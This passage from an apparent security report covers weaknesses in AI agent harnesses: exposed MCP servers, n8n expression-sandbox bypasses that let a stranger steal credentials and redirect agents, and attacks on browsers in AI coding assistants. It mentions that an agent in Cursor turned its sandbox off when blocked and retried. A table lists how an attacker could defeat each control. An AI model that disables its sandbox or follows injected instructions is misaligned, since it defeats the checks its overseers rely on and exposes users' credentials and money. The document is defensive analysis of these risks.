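Operators can adopt a protocol quickly without turning on its protections. A scan reported early in 2026 found 1,862 MCP servers on the open internet that required no login, according to Techzine's *Rapid adoption of AI agents exposes structural weakness in MCP*. Every server in a sample answered without credentials. The scan counted only unprotected servers, so it doesn't show what share of all servers was open.

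Even an MCP server that requires a login may run unknown code. OX Security examined 542,207 software components between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that OX could identify the owner of the source for 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of packages in npm, a large library of JavaScript software. OX could not verify the running code of 67% of the servers, because they ran on the publisher's own machines. These percentages seem to cover only components that OX had flagged as suspicious, so they probably overstate the problem for servers in general. But a publisher who runs the server can change the server's behavior without changing its name, address or certificate.

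None of these surveys counted signed plans, tamper-evident logs or write-scoped memory, so they give no indication of how many companies use them.

### When the attacker controls the harness

All of these controls depend on the harness, and an attacker may be able to take it over.

Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Weird Machine Compositors*, show how this can happen in n8n, a workflow platform that more than 230,000 organizations use. Its users write small expressions, for example to put a customer's name into a message. n8n evaluates these as code in the same process that runs the workflows and holds the stored credentials for every connected service. That process can also read the single key that encrypts the credentials, so an expression that escapes its restrictions can reach all of them.

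n8n tried to block dangerous expressions by rewriting them before they ran. Its rewriting code handled 25 of the 72 kinds of syntax in the language and let the other 47 pass unchanged. Cohen and Fogel reported a way around the restrictions on December 21, 2025. n8n fixed it within 48 hours, and they reported another on December 24. In January, n8n added nine more protections. In February, a new bypass avoided all nine, because they took effect only after the stage at which the expression escaped.

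Attackers could exploit another n8n flaw without an account. When a public form repeated a visitor's answer on its next page, n8n evaluated the page twice, and the second pass could treat the answer as code. Cohen and Fogel describe a scenario in which a stranger who fills in a contact form can steal every stored credential, intercept calls to AI services and make agents follow the stranger's instructions. The company's prompt filters and model controls would not detect the attack.

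Cohen and Fogel conclude that blocking known dangers can never work, partly because the language keeps gaining new syntax. The n8n history supports refusing whatever the checker doesn't recognize, a rule that would have stopped the February bypass, but it doesn't prove their conclusion for every product. Cohen and Fogel also found that evaluators in Airflow and Retool share a process with credentials or the credentials' encryption key, while Zapier runs users' code in a separate environment.

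A server can also leak its credentials without running any hostile code. In July 2026, Grafana (2026) disclosed a flaw with a severity rating of 8.6 in its MCP server for monitoring data. An outsider could name a false destination in a request, and the server would send its own access token there.

If the invoice system kept everything in one process, as n8n does, the attacker could get around each control:

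| Control | What the attacker could do | What could still limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Signed manifest | Sign a new one with a limit of 50,000 | A signing service that needs the bookkeeper's own login for a higher limit |
| Mutual TLS | Open valid connections in the name of any agent in the process | Short-lived certificates, once the attacker is out |
| Task allowlist | Skip the check and use the bank credentials directly | A payment limit at the bank |
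| Tamper-evident log | Record a register lookup that never happened | Outside witnesses, for records made earlier |
| Memory labels | Mark an email as trusted | A vendor register in a separate system |

### Moving decisions out of the harness

Everything in the last column sits outside the harness. A separate signer, like the one in Ghosh's design, keeps an attacker who compromises the harness from also getting the key. The signer also needs its own copy of the payment limit and its own connection to the vendor register, so that it doesn't sign whatever a compromised harness sends.

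*Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* (ElBendary, 2026) also separates the verifier that checks the conditions before an agent acts from the one that checks the result. Each verifier is tied to the hash of a single *contract*, a written specification of what the operation may do. If a verifier receives a different contract, the work stops and a person investigates. Changing a contract means rebuilding and redeploying its verifier, so an attacker can't loosen a rule by editing one file.

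In this design, ordinary code checks anything with an exact answer, such as formats, hashes and whether an agent's memory was reset after the last job. Models may flag suspicious content but cannot approve it. An agent can store a memory of how it did a task only if its account matches the recorded activity, which would make a false memory harder to plant. ElBendary supports the design with reasoning and a case study on screening resumes rather than formal proofs, and acknowledges that an incorrect contract would spread its errors through the system.

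For the invoices, one verifier could compare the proposed payment with the purchase order, and the other could compare the completed payment with the bank's record. The verifiers would have to run on a different machine from the harness and fetch the purchase order and the bank's record themselves. If they shared a process with the harness, an attacker who took over the harness would also control them.

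Human confirmation is the last safeguard before an irreversible action, but people often approve requests without reading them. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes attacks on the browsers inside AI coding assistants. Gal Weizman's company, Forever Security, reported file-theft attacks to Anthropic and Microsoft, but both declined the reports because users must first mark a project folder as trusted. Weizman replied that an assistant is useless in an untrusted folder, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". In Cursor, a web page hid a command behind a harmless-looking button, and the user could approve the command with a single keypress. When the sandbox blocked the command, the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again. Cursor has since fixed this flaw.

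What the screen shows can also mislead a careful user. In GitHub Copilot, a hostile page could make the address bar show the URL of GitHub's login page. A compromised harness could similarly show the bookkeeper a payment of 1,800 to a registered vendor while sending the bank an order for 1,900 to the unknown company.

The bookkeeper should therefore confirm payments in the bank's app on a separate device, where the bank displays the account and amount in the request it received. To keep people reading these prompts, the bank could ask only about new payees, changed account numbers and unusually large amounts. The 1,900 payment would trigger a prompt because the firm has never paid that company before.
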